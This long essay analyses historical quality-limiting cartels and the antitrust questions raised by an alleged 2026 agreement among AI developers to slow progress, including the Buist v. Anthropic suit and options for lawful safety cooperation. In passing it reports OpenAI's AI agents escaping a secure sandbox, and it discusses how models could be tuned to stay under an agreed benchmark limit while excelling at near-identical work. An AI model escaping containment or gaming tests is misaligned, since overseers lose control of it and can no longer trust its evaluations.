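James Krier and Edmund Ursin recount in *Pollution and Policy* (1977) that in 1964 California approved four exhaust devices made by independent companies, which triggered a state rule requiring such devices on 1966 models. The carmakers had said they could not be ready before the 1967 models, but they met the earlier date with systems of their own. This is decent evidence that they could have moved faster, though a company acting alone might also have stalled because it disliked the cost.

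Los Angeles officials had been pressing the carmakers for years before the government sued. The lawsuit ended without a trial. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969) describes eight months of negotiation that led to a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The companies paid no fine and admitted nothing. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information on emission control and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

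By 1973 the private plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue in their suits, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. No court has therefore established whether the agreement delayed the devices, or by how much.

### Exhaust no cleaner than the law required

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. Carmakers can remove about 90% of these gases by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more fluid removes more of the gases, but drivers dislike refilling the tank. A larger tank needs refilling less often but takes up space.

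On 25 June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, agreed to use tanks of 8 to 10 litres, according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. Each tank was meant to last about 10,000 km, which allows 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km. A company that wanted to inject twice as much would have needed a tank twice the size or had to tell buyers to refill it every 5,000 km. The agreement therefore limited how well the cars could clean their exhaust, although the companies did not fix a price or an emission figure. In 2011 they agreed on even smaller tanks.

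The companies discussed the tanks at regular technical meetings of a group called the "circle of five". They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use, which removed the uncertainty about how far each would go beyond the legal requirements, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. Anyone could measure a rival's tank once a car was on sale, but the meetings let each company learn its rivals' plans while it was still designing its own cars.

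BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that BMW's tanks were consistently well above the agreed sizes, and that the European Commission acknowledged this. Portolano Cavallo's account mentions no penalty for departing from the agreement, whereas Phoebus would have fined a member whose bulbs were too good. The Commission still fined BMW, because an agreement whose purpose is to restrict competition breaks EU law even if the companies do not carry it out.

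The conduct ended in October 2014, before the authorities knew of it. Daimler reported it the following year under the Commission's leniency programme, which spares the first company to confess. Investigators raided the companies in 2017. The Commission's 2019 charges covered particle filters for petrol cars as well as diesel exhaust cleaning, and went back to 2006, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. The final decision in July 2021 covered only diesel exhaust cleaning from 2009.

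Volkswagen paid €502 million in fines and BMW €373 million, Daily Sabah reported. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development.

In a letter to the companies, reproduced in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the Commission's competition department said it saw no reason to pursue their other joint work. The carmakers had jointly developed software for dosing AdBlue, standardised the filler neck so that any pump would fit, and set minimum quality requirements for parts. In each case a company could still make its own cars cleaner than the others'. The department also accepted that the companies could take a common position on future legislation, much the same practice that American carmakers had to give up in 1969, as long as they did not use it to coordinate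 in the market.

### Memory chips, display panels and engineers

Price cartels in technology were simpler to run. Between 1998 and 2002 the makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers, coordinated the prices they quoted to large customers such as Dell and Compaq, and checked one another by exchanging those quotes, mostly in one-to-one contacts. The cartel ended when the Justice Department began investigating in 2002. Micron cooperated in return for immunity. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty and paid $729 million in fines between them, and the European Commission imposed another €331 million in 2010.

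DRAM prices collapsed in 2001, in the middle of the conspiracy. The cartel's members could not hold prices up in a slump, and an outsider who looked only at prices would have thought the market was fiercely competitive.

Makers of LCD panels for monitors, laptops and televisions met about 60 times between 2001 and 2006, mostly in hotels in Taiwan, at what they called Crystal Meetings. They set target prices for each size of panel and shared their production plans, so each could see whether the others were preparing to sell more. Samsung reported the cartel, and authorities on three continents opened investigations in 2006. The European Commission fined the other members €649 million in 2010. A US jury convicted AU Optronics in 2012, and a judge fined it $500 million.

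The chip and panel makers were semicolluding, since they kept improving their products while they fixed prices. Chips stored more and screens grew larger.

Agreements on recruitment fall somewhere between agreements on price and agreements on innovation. From 2005, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm made a series of two-company agreements not to approach each other's employees. Recruiters kept lists of companies they were not to call. An engineer who received a forbidden call might mention it at work, so breaches were discovered quickly. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

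Justice Department investigators uncovered the agreements, and the companies settled in 2010 without a fine. Employees then sued and recovered $435 million. In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021), the economist Matthew Gibson estimates that the agreements reduced salaries at the companies involved by 5.6%. He compares pay before and after the investigation, using salaries that employees reported to the website Glassdoor. Nobody has measured the effect on innovation as carefully. Engineers take know-how with them when they change jobs, so the agreements probably slowed its spread, but employers may also have spent more on training people who were less likely to leave.

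### Which of these conditions do AI providers have?

AI providers have a measurable standard, at least for products on sale. Public benchmarks and independent testers measure their models, roughly as the Swiss laboratory tested bulbs for Phoebus, and anyone can read the results. Providers could easily write down a limit such as "no model may score above 80% on this hacking test", and Moonshot's weakening of its own model suggests that a developer can lower such a score on purpose.

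A benchmark is a worse way to enforce a quality limit than a bulb's lifespan, because a score depends on the tools and computing time the tester provides. Phoebus's members evaded the cartel's test by exploiting voltage, which the test did not control, and AI providers would have far more ways to evade a benchmark. A model could stay within the limit on the agreed test and still excel at nearly identical work.

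Testers also see only released models. This limit did not matter for Phoebus, because a member gained nothing from a long-lasting bulb until it sold one. But an AI provider can benefit greatly from an unreleased model, since its engineers can use it to build the next one. Providers could therefore use benchmarks to check compliance with an agreement on what to sell, but not with one on what to develop.

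AI providers also have regular contact through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members can meet as legitimately as the carmakers' engineers did. Such contact makes an agreement easier to reach but is not evidence of one. The forum has no known power to fine members or inspect their laboratories.

General Electric could inspect its licensees and charge them for selling too much because they could not make bulbs without its patents. The largest difference in AI is that no provider holds patents its rivals cannot work around. Computing capacity is the closest equivalent, since a provider that hosts a rival's training could in principle raise its price or refuse more capacity. But Anthropic buys computing from several companies and could move some of its work.

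Outsiders are also stronger in AI than they were against Phoebus, which left little of Europe's output to independents. In California, four devices from independent manufacturers were enough to end the carmakers' delay in adopting exhaust controls. An agreed limit on capability could last only if open-weight developers fell well behind the frontier providers or joined the agreement.

Lamp makers sold more bulbs when each one failed sooner, and AI providers that bill by the token likewise sell more tokens when their models use more to finish a task. These providers would gain from jointly making their models wordier, as long as no rival offered a concise one. Providers have the opposite incentive with subscribers, because each extra token costs them money and brings in no revenue.

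An agreement not to recruit one another's researchers would be much easier to police than a limit on models, because a few hundred people do much of the most important work and their moves are public within days. Google has already been party to such an agreement. If the spread of know-how between laboratories matters as much as it seems to, an agreement like this could slow development without anyone promising to hold back a model.

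### The cartels nobody found

The cases above are only those that came to light, and some took much longer than others. The table shows the years from the actual or alleged start of the conduct to the first court or agency finding, guilty plea or settlement.

| Case | Began | First official outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulbs | 1925 | 1949 | 24 |
| Smog devices (alleged) | 1953 | 1969 | 16 |
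| Exhaust cleaning | 2009 | 2021 | 12 |
| LCD panels | 2001 | 2008 | 7 |
| Memory chips | 1998 | 2004 | 6 |
| Recruitment | 2005 | 2010 | 5 |

Each of the three restrictions on quality took longer to surface than any of the three on prices or pay. Six cases are too few to prove much, and a world war delayed the first. But the pattern makes sense, because customers can see the price they pay and rarely know that a better product was possible. If quality cartels take longer to surface, more of them probably never do, so their rarity in the records is weak evidence that they were rare.

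Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in *Price Fixing* (1991) that a US price-fixing conspiracy had at most a 13 to 17% chance of getting caught in any year. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasts two years has a 28% chance of being caught, and one that lasts ten years has an 80% chance. Long-lasting cartels are therefore overrepresented among known cartels.

The bias also makes meetings look more necessary to collusion than they may be. Suppose that 100 groups of companies collude through meetings and 100 collude without them. If investigators catch 40 of the groups that meet and only two of the others, then 95% of the known cases involve meetings, although only half of the groups held any. Phoebus and the carmakers found meetings useful, but prosecuted cases cannot show whether rivals can restrict quality without them, since a prosecutor needs evidence of contact to bring a case.

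Countries where cartels were once legal offer a less biased sample. *Cartels Uncovered* (2018), by Ari Hyytinen, Frode Steen and Otto Toivanen, uses Finland's official cartel register to estimate how many industries had a cartel between 1951 and 1990, including industries for which the register had no information. Cartels tended to last once they had formed, and by the end of the period almost every manufacturing industry had one. Finnish companies did not face fines for forming cartels, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit for companies that do.

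## Did AI companies agree in 2026 to slow down?

The agreement that four AI subscribers alleged in September 2026 consists mostly of public essays and posts, unlike the Phoebus cartel's letters about fines and test results, which stayed private for decades. What the companies' leaders wrote is therefore mostly undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether they committed themselves to anything and whether any of the companies slowed down.

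### From the June essay to the September posts

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay saying it would pause if other developers verifiably did the same. The AI employees' petition mentioned earlier, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Its signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones.

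Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader proposal on the morning of 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The subscribers' complaint quotes it at length, and *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reproduces the main passages. Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He called for "industry-wide coordination" to set "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and argued that companies could then slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

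The leaders of three competitors replied the same day. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, reposted the proposal with the words "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and, according to the complaint, committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

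Amodei had foreseen a legal problem, and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the talks or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). He also said on 14 September that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

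### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent all paying US subscribers to the four services.

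They make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, arguing that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are restricting output and quality, as a cartel does. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the proposal and the replies as the acceptance. It also alleges that company representatives had been meeting regularly in a working group since July.

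These subscribers paid the same price as before, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually complain of a price increase. They say they will get less for their money, because a subscription is sold partly on the promise of better models, and they call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge.

The size of such a loss depends on when it starts. Suppose competition would raise the value of a $20 plan by 50 cents every month, and an agreement halves that improvement. If the effect were immediate, the plan would be worth 25 cents less than it would under competition in the first month and $3 less in the twelfth. The subscriber would lose $19.50 over the year, or $58.50 after US antitrust law triples the damages. But if new models take six months to reach customers, the shortfall starts in the seventh month and the year's loss is $5.25 before tripling.

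The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared. Levine reports that they concede the effect on products has not yet shown up, but they argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies plan to invest in and release. The concession hurts their claim for damages more than their request for an injunction, because the Clayton Act, which governs private antitrust suits, lets a court grant an injunction against a threatened loss. Damages would also require an estimate of how fast each company's models would have improved without the agreement, and nobody can observe that.

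Stan found in the complaint none of the internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes that one might expect in a conspiracy case, only named executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

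By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had answered the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is to hold the first case conference on 23 December 2026.

### Agreeing with Amodei, or agreeing to slow down

Altman's "I agree with Dario" can mean that he shares an opinion or that he is committing to act. Someone who says "I agree that we all need to drive less" has endorsed an opinion without promising to drive less. Section 1 requires more than a shared opinion. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

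Past agreements on quality set specific terms that members could obey or break. Phoebus set a bulb life of 1,000 hours, and the German carmakers settled on tanks of 8 to 10 litres. The passages quoted in the lawsuit contain no rate of progress, starting date or measure of capability. If Anthropic had doubled the size of its next training run on 13 September, Google could not have pointed to a promise that Anthropic had broken. By the logic of repeated games, an understanding this vague would probably not hold, because the parties could not identify violations.

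The leaders also endorsed different things. The July signatories wanted to slow automated AI development, which is only part of what Amodei wanted to slow in September. Hassabis connected the essay to a standards body, and a company can meet a safety standard without slowing down. Altman's remark about not waiting referred to "providing this confidence", which could mean jointly designing tests or coordinating the pace of development. In the same reply, he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements.

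Altman's alleged commitment to the first step helps the plaintiffs more than the posts do, because it concerns what OpenAI would do and not only what it believed. If that step was to slow training, the commitment would be much closer to an acceptance than anything Musk or Hassabis wrote. If the step was to share test results or let outsiders inspect its models, it would restrict nothing by itself, though it might help the companies carry out a later restriction.

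The second is Lehane's confirmation that the joint work began "several weeks" before 15 September. That means it started in August or earlier, before the essay that supposedly proposed it. This makes a public deal reached within a day less plausible, but a private one more plausible. An antitrust lawyer would want to know what the three companies discussed in those weeks, and no public statement gives the details.

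Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the executives who signed the July statement came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. There is therefore much less evidence against SpaceXAI, and it consists largely of Musk's three-word post. A jury could find that the other three companies conspired without SpaceXAI.

Plaintiffs alleging collusion usually struggle to prove an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises*, for example, the plaintiff could not show that the film distributors had agreed, even though they all behaved alike. The companies in *Buist* plainly communicated, but the plaintiffs have not yet shown that the companies behaved alike. The Justice Department would not have to wait for the companies to act alike, because rivals can violate section 1 by agreeing, even before anyone carries out the agreement. Subscribers suing for damages do have to show an injury, so their claim looks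 more vulnerable on harm than on agreement.

### When rivals signal in public

Competition authorities have treated public announcements as a means of collusion before. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight large US airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected their fares and sent them to travel agents and the other airlines. An airline could file a fare that would go on sale later, or attach an end date to an existing fare.

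The department alleged that the airlines used these dates to bargain. An airline would announce a $20 increase on a route, to start in two weeks, and watch the others. If they filed the same increase, the fare took effect. If one filed a smaller increase, the first airline could match it, and if nobody followed, it could withdraw its own. Nobody could buy the new fare before it took effect, so the airline lost no customers while it waited. The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing, the last of them in 1994, and accepted limits on announcing fares in advance, so no court decided whether such signals amount to an agreement.

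Container shipping lines in Europe similarly announced "general rate increases" on their websites and in the press, usually three to five weeks ahead, giving the amount per container, the route and the date. The European Commission was concerned that the announcements revealed each carrier's intentions to competitors but were of little use to customers, because they did not state the full price or bind the carrier. In 2016, 14 carriers offered commitments that the Commission made binding. Any price they announced would have to show the main parts of the total, would be a maximum for the stated period, and could appear no more than 31 days before it took effect. The Commission made no finding that they had broken the law.

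Both authorities considered who could use the message. Customers could hardly use a fare they could not yet buy, but competitors could. The result for the pacing essay is mixed. A subscriber can do little with the news that Anthropic favours slower progress. Unlike a general rate increase, though, the essay is useful to legislators, voters and researchers, and Amodei's proposal depended partly on persuading the government.

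| Announcement | Terms in public | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US airline fares, 1988–92 | Fare, route and date | Others allegedly matched, and the first airline kept, changed or withdrew the fare |
| Container freight rates | Increase per container, route and date | Carriers could still charge less |
| AirTran's bag fee, 2008 | A fee it would charge if Delta did | Delta introduced a fee, and AirTran followed |
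| Pacing essay and replies, 2026 | "Limits" on progress, with no rate or date | Two of the four released stronger models within about two months |

AirTran's remark is the closest match to Anthropic's June promise to pause if others did. In October 2008 the airline's chief executive told investment analysts that it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to do so while Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, did not. Delta announced a fee within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. Although both airlines had done what AirTran publicly suggested, passengers who sued them could not prove an agreement and lost. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2018. Delta had its own reason to introduce the fee, because it had just merged with Northwest, which already charged for bags.

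US law also lets the Federal Trade Commission challenge a public invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition, even if nobody accepts it. The FTC did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had told analysts on a call what prices the company would quote, and had warned that the price war would resume if its only major rival kept pursuing its customers. Only the FTC can bring a case under that law, so the *Buist* plaintiffs cannot use it. Valassis's message to its rival was also far more specific than anything in the pacing statements.

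EU law might take the exchange more seriously. The 2011 version of the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors treated a genuinely public announcement by one company as generally harmless. But it said a concerted practice was possible if competitors answered with announcements of their own, because companies can reach a common understanding through a series of strategic replies. On 12 September, one announcement drew three replies. If the Commission proved such an understanding, EU courts would presume that companies still active in the market had taken it into account, unless the companies proved otherwise.

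### Was the request for a waiver a sign of guilt?

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They also point out that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency has ordered the companies to slow down.

The request for clearance is weak evidence of guilt. A company would ask if its plan was lawful but close to the legal limit, or if it did not know where that limit was. A company that had already joined a secret cartel would have little reason to draw attention to it. In comments on the US guidelines for collaboration between competitors, the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, argues that no sensible and well-advised wrongdoer would choose a public written agreement when a handshake or a wink would do (AAI 2026). But it notes that rivals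 can often form a cartel through signalling and the exchange of information, which is what the *Buist* plaintiffs allege.

Altman's remark is harder to explain as caution. If everyone had agreed that the discussions needed a waiver, going ahead without one would look reckless. But Altman may have thought that the work OpenAI planned needed no waiver, and he would have been right if each company only tested and reported on its own models. His answer also differed from Amodei's proposal, since Amodei wanted the government to enable the talks and Altman was ready to start without it. Rivals can collude without agreeing on every detail, but this difference is a reason to doubt that they settled the terms that day.

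The companies had little prospect of getting a waiver quickly. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption to collaborate. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The companies' actions after those refusals are therefore better evidence of their intentions than the request. If the working group stopped discussing pace, or confined itself to safety tests, the companies probably made the request out of caution. If it went on to set limits on training, they did so knowing that nobody had given them permission.

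### The right to petition

Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would restrict competition. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case in which railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint attempts to influence the government, whatever the motive. The July statement asked the government to act, so this rule very likely protects it. The rule probably also covers Amodei's request for a waiver and any meeting at which the companies drafted a joint proposal to Congress. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to lobbying.

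The protection does not cover companies that restrict competition themselves. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who regularly defended poor clients in Washington, DC, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the boycott was illegal price fixing, although its target was the government and many people thought the cause was good. By the same reasoning, AI companies may jointly ask Congress to limit the size of training runs, but they may not agree to limit their own runs until Congress acts.

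Much of the case could depend on what was said at the meetings Lehane referred to. If the three companies only drafted a federal safety framework, they were petitioning the government, but if they also agreed to postpone their next training runs until the framework passed, they were restraining trade. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court allowed trial judges to admit lobbying, though protected, as background if it helps to explain other conduct. The plaintiffs could therefore use the July statement to show why the companies wanted to slow down together, even though signing it was lawful.

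### Did development slow?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. It scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale in early September. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a five-point gain would take about four months. It took a little over two, and Epoch AI judged that Fable 5.2 had exceeded the earlier trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and it roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

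These releases are good evidence against an agreement to hold back finished models. Two companies that had agreed to do so would not both have launched a record-level model within the next two months. The releases have no bearing on whether Google or SpaceXAI held anything back.

They are much weaker evidence about whether the companies agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs themselves say that a model takes months to develop, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before 12 September. If the companies had agreed that day to train their next models more slowly, customers would still have received the models already in progress, and the first delayed models would have been due in 2027.

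Even then, a modest slowdown would be hard to see. If the companies cut the pace of improvement by a fifth, the top score would rise by 11.2 points a year instead of 14. The gap after a year would be 2.8 points, about half the jump from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2, and an outsider could easily mistake it for an unlucky training run or a late launch. If the companies halved the pace, the gap would be seven points, which an outsider might notice.

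The trend may also be the wrong comparison. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. If AI speeds up AI research, progress without an agreement might be well above 14 points a year, and companies could beat the old trend while deliberately holding back. The plaintiffs would need to prove that progress would have been this fast without an agreement, and the companies could reply that this is guesswork.

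OpenAI did stop some work that autumn. Fortune reported on 26 September that it was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure "sandbox" meant to isolate them. Two days later, news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both events came soon after the essay, so the plaintiffs could present them as OpenAI keeping its side of an agreement. But the stated reasons were faults in OpenAI's own systems, which would have justified a pause even if Amodei had written nothing. The pause would look like part of an agreement if the other companies had stopped training for the same period without incidents of their own.

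Public tests cannot show what companies do with unreleased models. A company could delay its releases to appear cooperative while its engineers used a stronger model internally. It could also slow its training with no visible effect for months by releasing models it had already finished. The joint statement on cryptography shows that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models in testing in early December, but it does not show when they trained those models or whether they had planned to train them sooner.

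The companies' training schedules would show whether plans changed after 12 September, and notes from the working group would show why. If the schedules stayed the same, the posts were probably just opinions. If several companies postponed large training runs in the same weeks and their own records gave no separate reason, the plaintiffs would have evidence of the parallel conduct that their complaint lacks. The plaintiffs are unlikely to see either set of records unless the judge lets the case proceed to discovery.

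## Can competitors lawfully cooperate on AI safety?

In the United States, rival AI companies can lawfully do a good deal of safety work together, such as testing one another's models and writing common standards, but they have no legally secure way to agree on a pause in development. The *Buist* plaintiffs are already suing over an alleged slowdown much vaguer than a working pause agreement would have to be.

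### Why safety is a weak defence

A pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could condemn it as an output restriction under the per se rule, as it would an agreement among oil companies to pump less. The companies could then not defend the pause by arguing that it improved safety.

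Escaping the per se rule might not help competitors much, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so judges could not consider whether an industry would be safer without it. The rule of reason weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition, so safety by itself does not count as a benefit. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college athletes, the Court repeated that anyone who wants an exception to serve other social goals should ask Congress.

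AI companies defending a pause would make almost the same argument as the engineers, that competition pushes them to release dangerous products. They could argue that the engineers' ban covered every job, however simple, whereas a pause could apply only to models that failed a test. This would help only a little, since the Court objected to the kind of argument as well as the breadth of the ban.

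A better defence would be that safety benefits competition. Most customers cannot judge whether a model is safe. A common test lets them compare models, and developers can then compete on the results. But this justifies joint testing much better than it justifies agreeing to stop work.

Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. Companies could not count on that leniency, because a badly built bridge also often endangers people who are not the engineer's customers. Their lawyers have to advise them before any court rules. A company that joined a pause could face years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue, and a friendly federal government could not stop them. The company may therefore turn down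 a plan that a court would have allowed.

### Four versions of a pause

The most detailed proposal is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops work on it and on similar models, publishes no related research, and notifies the other developers, who also stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

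When one developer's model fails, most of the legal risk comes from the other developers stopping too. The company that halts its own failed model is looking after its product, but the others give up a chance to overtake a rival in return for its promise to do the same.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of the scheme. The table lists them from least to most risky under US antitrust law.

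| Version | Who promises what | Legal risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Nobody, because a law orders the pause | Almost none | Yes, if officials enforce it |
| Voluntary | Nobody, because each company decides alone | Low | Probably not |
| Common auditor | Each company promises the auditor to stop when any company's model fails | High, with some argument for the rule of reason | Possibly |
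| Contract | The companies promise one another to stop | Highest | Possibly |

Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk because section 1 requires an agreement. Public pressure to stop is not an agreement, even if every company gives in to it. The risk grows if companies announce their pauses in reply to one another, since plaintiffs can then allege an understanding, as those in *Buist* did.

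A contract carries the most risk because the companies would openly promise to limit research and supply. A plaintiff could use the contract as proof of an agreement, and a court might then apply the per se rule.

The auditor version is harder to classify. Each company signs only with the auditor, which tests everyone's models and tells the other companies when one fails. This is a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and the promise to stop when a rival fails supplies the rim, meaning the agreement among the rivals themselves, because the promise makes sense only if they have signed too. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no discretion would give the companies a respectable argument for the rule of reason. They could compare themselves to sports leagues, whose members must agree on some rules to have a product at all. The comparison is weak, since an AI company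 can release a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. The argument would be much stronger if the auditor stopped only the company whose model had failed, because the arrangement would then resemble ordinary product certification, but the other companies could race ahead.

Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause work also prove that the companies agreed to it. An effective pause needs a commitment, a duty to notify, verification and consequences for anyone who breaks it. Verification matters most, because an understanding to hold back is far easier to sustain when an auditor reports violations within a month than when rivals need a year to discover them. But the auditor's contracts and reports would be a plaintiff's best evidence. To avoid leaving such evidence, companies would have to rely on vague statements, which nobody can enforce.

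### What the companies already do together

The main channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary information-sharing scheme for members, announced in March 2025. Felstead notes that the forum has published few details of how the scheme works. Start-ups and SpaceX's AI business are not members, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

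Companies also test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the findings. These tests carry little antitrust risk, because neither company promised to restrict anything and customers could read the results. Felstead would like such tests to cover unreleased models, where they could prevent more harm. But a company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the rival is about to sell and roughly when, which would be as useful for policing a cartel as for policing a safety pause.

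Antitrust worries have held back cooperation against distillation more than they have held back joint testing. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that copying models through distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Evidence of copying is scattered among many companies, which could pool the network addresses, account details and request patterns that reveal who is copying. Meserole said antitrust concerns had made members wary even of discussing how to detect copying, and that they had not yet discussed how to stop it.

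*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) suggests that AI companies have some room to share information about customers who cheat them. Cement makers had told one another about contractors who ordered more cheap cement than their contracts entitled them to, and the Supreme Court allowed it because sellers may help one another avoid fraud. A customer who opens accounts under false names to copy a model resembles those contractors. The companies would be safest if they shared the evidence and each decided for itself whom to block. An agreement to block the same customers would look more like a group boycott. The companies' motives would also be mixed, because distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may put dangerous skills into models that anyone can download, but it also produces the cheap open-weight models that limit what frontier providers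 can charge.

### Guidance, review letters and joint ventures

From 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a project. One zone covered collaborators with a combined market share of up to 20%. Another covered joint research where at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Frontier providers would rarely have qualified. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a share above 20%, according to Counterpoint Research's figures for worldwide revenue. A pause by every leading developer would leave no close substitutes.

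The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the document relied on outdated policy and no longer reflected the case law. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to replace the guidelines. Just Security reports that RAND, the Mercatus Center and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those asking for guidance specific to AI. The agencies had issued none when that article appeared in the summer.

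New guidance would be quick to write and easy to correct, but it would cover only what federal officials intend to do. A subscriber or a state attorney general could still sue, and the next administration could withdraw the guidance. In cybersecurity, the agencies said in April 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about threats. Companies still hesitated, and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

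A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department replies that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, that it might, or that it declines to say. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these procedures often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. The delay is partly the agencies' choice, since in March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days. A review letter would suit a standing programme, such as monthly tests of one another's unreleased models, better than a pause. To approve a pause, officials would have to say they did not intend to challenge an output restriction, and private plaintiffs could sue anyway.

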